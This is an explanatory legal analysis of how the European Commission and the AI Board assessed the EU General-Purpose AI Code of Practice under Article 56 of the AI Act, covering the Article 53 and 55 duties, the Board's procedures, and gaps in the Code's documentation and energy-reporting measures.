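# How the Commission and the AI Board assessed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

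## What is the Code, and who had to assess it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind chatbots and coding assistants. It exists because of the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which places duties on these companies from 2 August 2025. The Code offers them a practical way to show that they meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025.

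Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires a published assessment of whether such a code covers the relevant duties. In 2025 the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were responsible for that assessment. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed that the Code was adequate.

### The duties behind the Code

Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which includes the Act's definitions in the text of the article, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. This definition covers a language model that translates, writes software and answers legal questions, but not a model that only reads number plates.

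The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away free of charge makes no difference. Every provider comes under Article 53, and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties:

- Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
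- Give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations.
- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works under the 2019 copyright directive.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

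A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the model's weights, architecture and usage information public. It must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm in the EU that the most capable models could cause.

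Few providers have models in that class. The usual marker is the amount of computation that went into training, and the compliance guide *EU AI Act* puts it at more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Providers above the line owe everything in Article 53 and, under Article 55, four things more. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the wording on evaluation and risk, while the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert identifies the points on incidents and cybersecurity:

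- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- Report serious incidents.
- Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission. That duty is not in Article 55, so the assessors did not have to compare it with the Code.

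### Why the law uses a code

These provisions are short and broad. The Act does not specify which evaluation protocols reflect the state of the art or how much risk mitigation is enough, so a company reading only Article 55 would have to guess. In EU product law, the details usually come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

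In the summer of 2025, providers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standard to follow. The European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) describes the Code as a tool to ease compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2), reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, gives providers of systemic-risk models the same option. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

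The Code is a stopgap by design, but the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. That promise depended on the Commission and the member states endorsing the Code.

### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office organised the drafting but did not write the Code itself. It opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and held an online kick-off on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page from the drafting period, describes the method. Participants, who included model providers, companies building on the models, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics, joined four working groups. The AI Office chose each group's chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts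 who had put themselves forward. In each round, participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

Model providers, as the Code's main addressees, also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, before any draft was public.

The first draft followed on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the experts based it partly on a consultation the AI Office had organised. A second draft came out on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025.

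Before the July text appeared, the member states that would later assess the Code followed its drafting through the AI Board and one of its sub-groups. The minutes of the Board's third meeting, in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), record that on 24 March members welcomed the changes in the third draft. Several also asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, in a discussion that covered various guidelines as well as the Code. The AI Office scheduled a technical briefing on the draft for 3 April.

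### The three chapters

The final Code contains twelve commitments in three separately written chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches the chapters to the articles of the AI Act.

The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers. The Transparency chapter covers the documentation duties of Article 53, and its main part is a Model Documentation Form on which a provider can record the necessary information in one place. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies with systemic-risk models, and sets out practices for managing those risks under Article 55.

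The Code has no separate chapter on the public summary of training content. The AI Office developed the template for this summary in a parallel process, and the Commission published it on 24 July 2025, as Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) notes. The Commission also issued guidelines on key concepts, including which companies count as providers of general-purpose models.

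A company can sign part of the Code. The Commission lists 28 signatories to the whole text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

### The two assessors

In August 2025, Article 56 of the Act gave the assessment to "the AI Office and the Board". Under Article 3(47), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office is a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office is therefore not an independent agency, and its assessment of the Code was legally the Commission's own. It is a department that has no members and takes no votes. Its staff include technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, according to the European Commission's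 *European AI Office*.

The AI Office was still new when it reviewed the Code. The Commission had launched the Office in June 2024, and a year later data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported that it had more than 100 experts. They were spread over six units whose work ranged from AI safety to health and robotics, so only some of them worked on the risks of advanced models. In 2026, the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI safety, according to a parliamentary reply by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

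Each of the 27 EU member states designates one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. Only these representatives vote. The AI Office also attends, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, takes part as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. One of the member state representatives chairs the Board. Poland held the chair in March 2025, and Cyprus held it a year later, during its rotating presidency of the EU, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

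Under Article 65, the Board's rules of procedure set the voting arrangements, and the representatives adopt those rules by a two-thirds majority. The Board made its formal decisions by consensus, at least at its March 2025 meeting. Article 66, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 66 AI Act*, gives the Board the general task of advising and assisting the Commission and the member states so that they apply the Act consistently. Assessing a code of practice was a rather unusual job for the Board, because the Act made it a joint assessor and not only an adviser.

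The Board also relies on the Commission's AI Office, which provides its secretariat, convenes its meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Office had appointed the experts who wrote the Code and coordinated the drafting, and it would later enforce the duties that the Code addresses. Article 65 requires the Board to organise itself so as to safeguard its objectivity and impartiality. But because the Commission provides the secretariat, the Board's independence from the Commission comes from the governments that appoint its members.

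Article 56 has changed since the 2025 assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gives the assessment to the Commission alone, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

### From the missed deadline to the start of the duties

The Act set two dates for the Code, both listed in Holistic AI's *Article 56*. Codes of practice had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code could be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself through an implementing act, which is legally binding. The experts missed the May date by more than two months, which left 22 days between the Code's publication and the finding that it was adequate.

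- 2 May 2025: the legal deadline for codes of practice passed without a final text.
- 30 June 2025: the AI Board held its fourth meeting. The next full meeting on the European Commission's list is that of 24 October.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the Code.
- 24 July 2025: the Commission published the template for the public summary of training content.
- 1 August 2025: the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate.
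- 2 August 2025: the duties of Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. The AI Office's power to enforce them started a year later for new models, and starts in August 2027 for models already on the market.

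## What does Article 56 require the assessors to check?

Article 56(6) of the AI Act, in the final text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether codes of practice "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". It also required them to publish "their assessment of the adequacy" of the codes. The Act defines neither "cover" nor "adequacy", and how strict the assessment must be depends on whether the two words mean the same thing.

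Other paragraphs of Article 56 describe what a good code contains, but in weaker terms than paragraph 6.

### What a code should contain

Paragraph 2 sets the minimum content. A code should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including four issues:

- how providers keep their technical documentation, and the information they give to companies building on their models, up to date as markets and technology change;
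- how detailed the public summary of training content should be;
- which types of systemic risk exist at EU level and, where appropriate, where they come from;
- how providers assess and manage those risks, and how they document that work.

The list omits copyright policy, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but a code must also cover these to meet the minimum, because they are duties under Articles 53 and 55. The item on managing risks requires measures that are proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. The measures must also reflect the ways risks can emerge along the AI value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build on it and use it.

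Under paragraph 4, a code should set out specific objectives and contain commitments or measures "to ensure the achievement of those objectives". Where appropriate, these should include key performance indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a commitment is having its intended effect. For example, if a code committed companies to repairing dangerous flaws, an indicator might be the number of days between discovery and repair. Paragraph 4 also requires the code to take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including the people the models affect.

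Under paragraph 5, companies that take part in a code should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results, measured against the indicators where appropriate. Indicators and reporting must reflect differences in size and capacity, so a start-up need not report on the same scale as Google. The AI Office alone is responsible for paragraph 5, but it shares responsibility for paragraphs 2 and 4 with the Board.

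### "Shall" and "shall aim to ensure"

Under paragraphs 2, 4 and 5, the responsible bodies "shall aim to ensure" certain outcomes, so they must try to achieve them but need not succeed. Under paragraph 6, they "shall" assess and publish, which they must actually do. A code without performance indicators would have put the AI Office and the Board in breach of paragraph 4 only if they had not seriously tried to get them included. But they would have breached paragraph 6 by publishing no assessment, or one that ignored Article 55, however hard they had tried.

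The softer wording fits how codes are drawn up. Under paragraph 1, reproduced in *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates this work. Independent experts wrote the Code and companies were free not to sign it, so the Office could hardly guarantee its content, but it fully controlled its own assessment.

It is less clear whether the assessors had to test a code against paragraphs 2, 4 and 5. On a strict reading they did not, because the assessment clause refers only to Articles 53 and 55. A code with no indicators could then pass, as long as its commitments covered every duty. One could argue that paragraph 4 would have little force if the only formal check on a code did not cover it, but the strict reading is closer to the text. Even on that reading, Article 56 did not prevent the assessors from treating good indicators and regular reporting as evidence that a code was adequate.

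Paragraph 2 lists the public summary of training content as an issue for codes, but the AI Office dealt with it in a separate template. Leaving it out of the code is easy to defend under paragraph 2, which only sets an aim. It is harder to reconcile with paragraph 6, because the summary is one of the main duties in Article 53, and a code with no commitments on it does not, by itself, cover that duty. The best answer is probably that the template already shows providers how to comply, which leaves little for a code to add.

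### Coverage and adequacy

An invented clause shows how far apart the two key words could be. Suppose a code contained this commitment on testing:

*Signatories will evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that they consider to be state of the art.*

The clause covers the main elements of Article 55's evaluation duty, but the words "that they consider" let each company set its own standard. A company could have two employees spend an afternoon working through a one-page script of hostile prompts, call this state of the art, and still comply. The clause sets no minimum and gives the AI Office nothing to measure, so it is not adequate if adequacy means that the measures must be capable of doing their job.

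Article 56 can reasonably be read as requiring only the checklist. Paragraph 6 describes a single assessment before publication, and the only stated subject of that assessment is coverage. On this reading, "their assessment of the adequacy" just names the result. Paragraph 9 fits this reading because it refers to the AI Office finding a code inadequate "following its assessment under paragraph 6". Paragraph 6 also deals with effectiveness separately, requiring the two bodies to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether codes achieve their objectives. "Regularly" applies to the monitoring and not to the assessment of coverage. That division makes sense because nobody can observe whether commitments work before companies have carried them out.

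But this argument proves less than it seems to. An assessor can see that the invented clause is too weak by reading it, without years of data.

The duties also contain standards of quality, such as "state of the art" in the duty to evaluate models, so a clause that permits outdated tests covers a weaker duty than the one in the Act. Article 55 uses "cover" to mean more than "mention". Under that article, harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations", which would make little sense if mentioning an obligation were enough to cover it. Recital 117, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, likewise refers to the AI Office assessing a standard as "suitable to cover the relevant obligations" (quoted from DATUREX's *Recital 117*).

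The purpose of a code supports the same conclusion, because a company that followed the invented clause would have shown very little about its compliance.

The Commission later described the test in similar terms for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which was due for assessment under the same Article 56(6) in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the assessments would establish whether adherence to that code "adequately ensures compliance" and whether companies could rely on it. This requires judging whether the measures are sufficient, which a checklist could not do. However, the explanation is only a website Q&A about different duties, so it is better evidence of how the Commission thinks than of what the law means.

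The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* made the meaning of "cover" less clear in July 2026. The Commission must now assess whether adherence to a labelling code is "adequate to ensure compliance", but the amended text still uses "cover" for codes on general-purpose models. The difference could mean that "cover" requires less. However, the new rule on labelling codes also refers to the procedure in Article 56(6), which suggests that the legislators had one kind of assessment in mind. Both inferences are weak evidence of what the legislators meant by "cover" when they adopted the original text two years earlier.

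On the most defensible reading of the 2024 text, the assessors must check whether a provider that kept all its commitments would thereby meet each of its duties. The invented clause fails this test because a company could honour it and still breach Article 55. A code could pass and still do little to reduce risk, for instance because the Act's duties were too modest or because signatories broke their word. The first assessment did not have to settle those matters.

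This reading leaves much to judgement. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, counts adequacy among the concepts in the Act that lack clear boundaries, and argues that such ambiguities give the AI Office substantial discretion. The final Code gave the assessors reason to use that discretion. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered, which gives providers some leeway. A code for very different companies has to leave them some choices, but leeway becomes a gap when the AI Office cannot tell from the text whether a company has kept its commitment.

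### Measures that go beyond the law

During the drafting, many companies worried that the Code would demand too much. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, industry argued that it should not impose obligations beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society organisations pushed for stronger measures such as mandatory external assessments.

The assessment clause offers little support for the companies' position. "At least" in paragraph 2 sets a minimum but no maximum. A code with extra commitments still covers every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and "adequate" ordinarily means good enough. An assessor who thought a code went too far would therefore have struggled to call it inadequate on that ground alone.

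Article 56 sets some limits on how much a code should demand. Risk measures must be proportionate, reporting must reflect a company's size, and the interests to be taken into account under paragraph 4 include those of providers. But these limits all appear in the paragraphs on what the AI Office and the Board should aim for, so they apply more to drafting a code than to assessing it. The main protection for a company that considers a code excessive is that it does not have to sign.

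That protection is weaker than it looks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code says companies that don't sign are expected to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the Code. These companies may also face more requests for information. So a commitment that goes beyond the law can become a standard for companies that never accepted it. This would have been a good reason to check whether the Code went beyond the Act as well as whether it fell short, but Article 56 did not require the assessors to check whether it went beyond the Act.

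Checking whether a measure exceeds a duty in the Act would also have been difficult, because someone must first interpret the duty. If a code requires companies to bring in outside evaluators, for example, this may add to Article 55, or it may simply be what the state of the art now involves. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests separating core compliance requirements from aspirational best practices, so that companies do not face penalties for missing the voluntary extras. It concedes that this does little to resolve disputes over what the Act requires.

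### The possible outcomes

Paragraph 6 sets no deadline or form for the assessment and no procedure for reaching a joint view. It also does not provide for conditional approval. The assessors could not rewrite a code, although paragraph 8 allowed the AI Office to encourage and facilitate its later adaptation. If a code had one repairable gap, they would have had to either accept it and press for a revision, or find it inadequate.

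The Commission and the Board issued separate assessments in 2025, as Digital Policy Alert noted, although the phrase "their assessment" suggests one joint document. The Act had no rule for settling a disagreement between the two bodies, and the consequences of an objection depended on which one made it.

| AI Office's finding | Board's finding | Consequence under the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance |
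| Not adequate | Not adequate | The Commission may adopt common rules |
| Not adequate | Adequate | The Commission may adopt common rules |
| Adequate | Not adequate | The finding opens no route to common rules, and reliance on the code is uncertain |

The imbalance comes from paragraph 9, which allows the Commission to set common rules if "the AI Office deems" a code inadequate. Neither that paragraph nor the matching passage in recital 117 mentions the Board. Because the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, the Commission's own negative finding would have allowed it to set those rules.

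Common rules would have been more forceful than a code because they would have applied to all providers, including those that had never wanted a code. The member states would still have had a say, because paragraph 9 requires the examination procedure, in which a committee of their representatives votes on the Commission's draft. But the Commission "may" adopt such rules and does not have to. If it had rejected the Code and adopted no common rules, the duties of Articles 53 and 55 would still have applied, and each provider would have had to find its own way to prove compliance.

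If only the Board had found the Code inadequate, it would have been unclear whether providers could rely on it. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers may rely on the Code once both the AI Office and the Board have assessed it as adequate, which implies that the Board could have prevented reliance. A signatory could have contested this, because Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not expressly require the Board's agreement. The Commission would also have had no power under Article 56(9) to replace the Code. The 2026 amendment ruled out this situation for later codes.

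The timing is also ambiguous. Recital 117 allows common rules if, by the time the Act becomes applicable, a code is unfinished or the AI Office has not found it adequate. Article 56(9) applies the date of 2 August 2025 to an unfinished code, but introduces a negative finding with a second "if" and no date. The article prevails over the recital, which has no binding force. The most natural reading is therefore that the Commission could still have adopted common rules if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate after 2 August 2025.

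## What did the Commission and the Board decide in August 2025?

The Commission and the AI Board both found the Code adequate, so the AI Act's rules for a rejected code never applied. The Commission issued an Opinion, and the Board issued a separate document that the Commission's website calls an "adequacy assessment". The Commission publishes both on its page about the Board, where it dates the result to 1 August 2025 and describes the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act.

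### Why the finding came from the Commission

Article 56(6) assigned the assessment to the AI Office, but the Commission issued the Opinion. The Act treats the two as one, so the Commission's Opinion fulfilled the Office's duty. The Commission's press release of 10 July had already named the member states and the Commission, not the AI Office, as the bodies that would endorse the Code.

This made the finding the position of the whole Commission, not just of the AI Office, which had organised the drafting. A second set of reviewers probably did not check it, because the Commission's specialists on general-purpose models work in the AI Office.

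Under the EU treaties, opinions are not binding. The compliance software company Dastra calls the endorsement an "adequacy decision", which is a little misleading. In EU law, that term usually means a binding decision that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough.

### What the Commission concluded

In the Opinion's central conclusion, quoted by Dastra, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55" and "meets the aims according to Article 56".

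The first part answers the question that the Act required the assessors to answer. It also combines two words that the Act leaves undefined, "cover" and "adequacy". The word "adequately" would add nothing if a code could cover a duty simply by mentioning it. The Commission therefore seems to have judged the quality of the commitments as well as their presence, but the wording doesn't show how strictly.

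With the second part, the Commission went further than a strict reading of Article 56(6) required. The aims of Article 56 include specific objectives, performance indicators where appropriate, regular reporting and due account of the interests of the people affected. The Commission could have left these out of its assessment. Because it included them, it had to take a position on a Code that has no formal performance indicators.

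### The findings on the three chapters

The legal basis of the Opinion is Article 56(6), according to *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission found that the Code sets clear objectives, fits the legal framework and gives companies practical tools, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

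The Code's main transparency tool is the Model Documentation Form. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Opinion links the transparency part of the Code to Annex XI of the Act, which lists the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation. Article 53 requires this documentation only in general terms, while the annex gives an assessor specific items to look for in the form.

According to CADE, the Commission also warned that taking part in the Code does not replace a company's wider obligations under EU law, particularly on copyright. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law. The Code can be adequate for that duty, but a signatory that follows the whole copyright chapter could still infringe someone's rights and lose a lawsuit brought by a publisher.

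On the safety and security chapter, the Opinion describes procedures for evaluating models, reporting serious incidents, protecting models against attack and governing risk inside the company. The Commission also pointed to the chapter's detailed appendices on types of risk and ways to mitigate them.

Much of this describes the Code without testing it. An appendix that lists types of risk shows that the Code covers risk assessment, but not that a company using the list would meet its duty under Article 55. CADE and Werner (2025), in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool*, an article for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, both report the Commission's conclusion on that point, but neither reports a comparison of each commitment with each duty. Werner lists incident reporting among the obligations that the Commission considered sufficiently addressed, but reports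 no finding on the criteria for reporting, which lawyers had identified as unsettled.

The conclusion on Article 53 also covers the public summary of training content, so strictly it holds only for the Code together with the Commission's separate template for that summary.

### The missing performance indicators

The experts had originally planned to include performance indicators. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, discussed indicators alongside commitments and measures as parts of the Code and included some preliminary examples. By the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, they had dropped the indicators and sharpened the commitments on reporting.

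The Commission acknowledged in its Opinion that the final Code had no formal indicators. According to CADE, it still found the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for current implementation. Werner adds that the Commission encouraged exploring performance metrics in later versions and expanding reporting over time.

This position is consistent with Article 56(4), which made indicators only an aim. There was also a practical reason to wait, since many of the Code's safety practices were new and a badly chosen indicator can do harm. For instance, if the Code had measured companies by the number of adversarial tests they ran, a company could have improved its score by running many easy ones.

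However, reporting is only a partial substitute for indicators. A company can report that it tested a model, found a weakness and changed the model. Without an agreed measure, the AI Office must work out for itself whether the change made the model safer, and it will struggle to compare companies. Article 56(5) treats reports and indicators as complementary.

The Commission's reasoning is also less convincing for the Transparency and Copyright chapters. CADE and Werner both single out systemic risk when they describe the reporting commitments, but most providers have no model with systemic risk. Article 53 requires those providers to give the authorities their technical documentation on request, which is different from reporting regularly on how they carry out a code. The Commission could fairly defend light reporting on the grounds that their models pose less risk and that Article 56(5)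 allows for lighter reporting by smaller companies. But this does not explain how the AI Office would learn whether the commitments in those two chapters were working.

The Commission could not approve the Code on the condition that indicators be added by a certain date, because conditional approval was not an option. The duty on indicators was so soft that rejecting an otherwise sound Code only for lacking them would have been hard to justify.

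### Affected people and later review

The Commission concluded that the Code met the aims of Article 56, and so implied that it took due account of the people whom the models affect. Neither CADE nor Werner reports a specific finding on this point, although both mention the multi-stakeholder drafting process, which let civil society groups argue for those people. An assessor would have to look at which of the groups' proposals the experts accepted, and why they rejected the rest, to judge whether the Code took due account of their arguments.

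The Commission presented its finding as open to revision. According to CADE, the Commission expects the AI Office to monitor the Code and coordinate updates at least every two years. New technology, emerging risks or experience with enforcement could prompt changes, and the Commission can reassess whether the Code is adequate. The Code's lack of indicators is easier to accept if these updates happen.

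### How the Board could reach its finding

The Board drew up its rules of procedure in September 2024 (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). They allow it to adopt an opinion or other document either at a meeting or in writing.

The Board tries to reach consensus at its meetings. The chair can declare a consensus if no member objects, but any member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs a simple majority of all members, or 14 of the 27 member states. Members can make statements before the vote, and the Board must take these into account when it finalises the document.

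In a written procedure, the AI Office sends the document to the members and gives them at least five working days to vote. A simple majority again decides, but a member that does not reply counts as agreeing. The chair and the AI Office may first invite comments on a draft, and must allow at least 14 days for them.

The Board probably used the written procedure to assess the Code. The Commission lists no full Board meeting between the Code's publication and 1 August. The Board's second finding of this kind, on the code for labelling AI-generated content, also fell between meetings. The Commission dates it to 9 July 2026, and the nearest Board meetings were on 11 June and 17 September.

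The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the AI Board's rules of procedure may have changed by August 2025. The AI Office asked governments to nominate members for a sub-group on those rules in a letter dated 2 April, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Rules of Procedure’ AI Board sub-group* (European Commission, 2025).

If the Board did vote in writing under the 2024 rules, its approval is weak evidence of how many governments examined the Code. If five governments had replied in favour and the other 22 had not replied, all 27 would have counted as agreeing. The proposal would have failed only if at least 14 governments had replied and withheld their agreement. The same number could have stopped the written procedure and forced the AI Office to call a meeting.

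Any member state that did not reply may still have reviewed the Code. Member states had followed the drafting for months, and a government that was content with the final text had no need to write back. The approval is good evidence that no majority of member states opposed the Code, but much weaker evidence that each of them had checked it against Articles 53 and 55.

The rules also left just enough time for a round of comments. If the members had received a draft assessment on 10 July, the day the Code came out, the 14 days for comments and five working days for the vote would have ended on 31 July.

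### Votes, dissent and minutes

The European Commission announced the Board's finding without giving a vote count or mentioning any dissent. The decision may still not have been unanimous, since the Board's rules allowed it to approve the Code with as many as 13 member states against.

The form of the vote also affects what the public can learn about disagreement. The European Artificial Intelligence Board requires "meaningful and complete" minutes of its meetings that summarise the discussion, and the AI Office must publish them, subject to confidentiality. The European Commission's minutes of the March 2025 meeting summarise the discussion and list 26 member states among the participants.

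The rules require much less for a written procedure. The AI Office must inform the members of the outcome within three calendar days of the deadline, but the rules do not specifically require it to publish the replies. A government could therefore have objected to the Code without any public record of the objection. Anyone can apply for the replies under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which also apply to the Board.

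### How far the Board's assessment was its own

The Board was a joint assessor of the Code, so it should have formed its own view. The Commission's Opinion left the Board to do so separately, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Public discussion of the finding understandably centred on the Commission's reasons, since the Commission would enforce the Act and companies wanted to know how it read the Code. CADE, Werner and Dastra all describe the Opinion, but none attributes a separate reason to the Board, so their accounts cannot show whether the Board tested the Code independently or mainly agreed with the Commission.

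The Board's working arrangements made independent analysis difficult. Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office sends out the draft opinions on which the Board votes. It also chairs the Board's sub-groups, which examine specific issues, although their members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. So if a sub-group compared the Code with the Act for the Board, it was chaired by the AI Office, which had organised the drafting of the Code.

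National governments were a more likely source of independent scrutiny. Their officials could study the Code, consult their own experts and tell their representative how to vote. A national representative also chaired the Board, and Denmark was due to take over the chair on 1 July 2025 under the rotation in the 2024 rules. The chair's consent mattered in a written procedure because, under the rules, the chair and the AI Office propose the procedure together.

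## Does the Code cover the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53?

The Code has measures for three of the four main duties in Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on a model, and a copyright policy. It has none for the public summary of training content, which the Commission covered in a separate template. The documentation measures follow the Act closely, with a few omissions. The copyright measures match the Act less closely, because the most specific ones apply only to web crawling by the provider or on its behalf.

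The Commission's conclusion that the Code "adequately covers" Article 53 applies to all four duties. The table lists more specific points from the Opinion, as reported by Digital Policy Alert and CADE.

| Duty in Article 53(1) | Matching part of the Code | Specific points in the Opinion | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation for the authorities | Transparency chapter, Measures 1.1 to 1.3, and the Model Documentation Form | The Code addresses the documentation in Annex XI, and the Form is a practical tool | Evaluation results for most models; how to measure energy use |
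| (b) Information for companies building on the model | Transparency chapter, Measures 1.1 to 1.3, and the Form | None reported | How these companies learn about a model's limitations without asking |
| (c) Copyright policy | Copyright chapter, Measures 1.1 to 1.5 | Taking part in the Code does not replace duties under copyright law | Data that others collected; opt-outs other than robots.txt |
| (d) Public summary of training content | None | None reported | Whether the separate template asks for enough detail |

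### Technical documentation

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains one commitment and three measures. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to document all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They can use the Form or their own format. They must update the information when it changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Measure 1.2 governs who receives the information. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check its quality and protect it from unintended changes.

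The Form follows Annex XI of the EU AI Act almost item by item. For training data, for example, the annex requires the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it detects unsuitable sources and biases. The Form has a field for each of these, but some answers can contain little detail. For provenance, a company ticks boxes such as "web crawling" or "user data" and does not have to name any website or dataset. The recommended lengths for all the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, including 400 for the training process and 20 for the model's architecture.

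A bigger problem is that the Form has no field for the results of the model's evaluation, which Article 53 requires the documentation to include. Providers of systemic-risk models must record these results under the Safety and Security chapter, but any other provider could complete the Form without recording any. Measure 1.2 lets the AI Office request additional information, but a provider cannot supply results it never recorded.

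Article 53 names evaluation results for every provider, so a provider could keep its commitments under the Code and still fall short of its legal duty. The experts may have followed the annex, which mentions evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, but the annex sets a minimum. The gap is small because developers routinely test their models before release, and adding one field to the documentation form would close it.

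National authorities also receive less detail than the AI Office. The Office receives the number of parameters (the internal values set in training) to two significant figures, while a national authority receives only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. National authorities must also send their requests through the Office. Article 53 names both as recipients without this distinction. The difference probably matters little, because national authorities would mainly use the documentation to supervise high-risk products built on another company's model, and a range should usually be enough for that.

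### Energy use, from the annex to the Form

Energy use is a good test of how closely the Form follows the annex, because the annex covers it in a few words and the Form has several fields for it. The EU AI Act requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computational resources it used.

The Form deals separately with training and inference (running the finished model to answer users). For training, the provider gives the energy used in megawatt-hours and explains how it measured or estimated the figure. If a cloud company or chip supplier will not share the information needed for an estimate, the provider may enter "N/A" but must state what kind of information it lacks. The AI Office can still ask for the amount of computation, which has its own field. All of this fits the annex well.

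For inference, the provider reports how many operations the model performs on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and describes the task and the hardware. The Form does not require the provider to report the energy used. According to a footnote, this energy is part of the model's energy consumption under the annex, but it is left out because it depends on more than the model, and the Form covers only what depends on the model alone.

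That makes sense as engineering, since the same model uses more electricity on old chips than on new ones. It is harder to reconcile with the law, because the annex allows computation as a substitute only when energy consumption is unknown. A company that runs its model in its own data centres may know how much electricity it uses, but the Form still lets it leave this figure out.

The training figures raise a different problem, because providers can choose how to calculate them. The Form gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations as an example of a training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, the run takes about 17 million chip-hours and uses about 17,000 megawatt-hours. If the chips work at half that speed for the same power, the energy use doubles. Two providers could make these different assumptions about identical training runs, explain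 them honestly and both keep their commitments.

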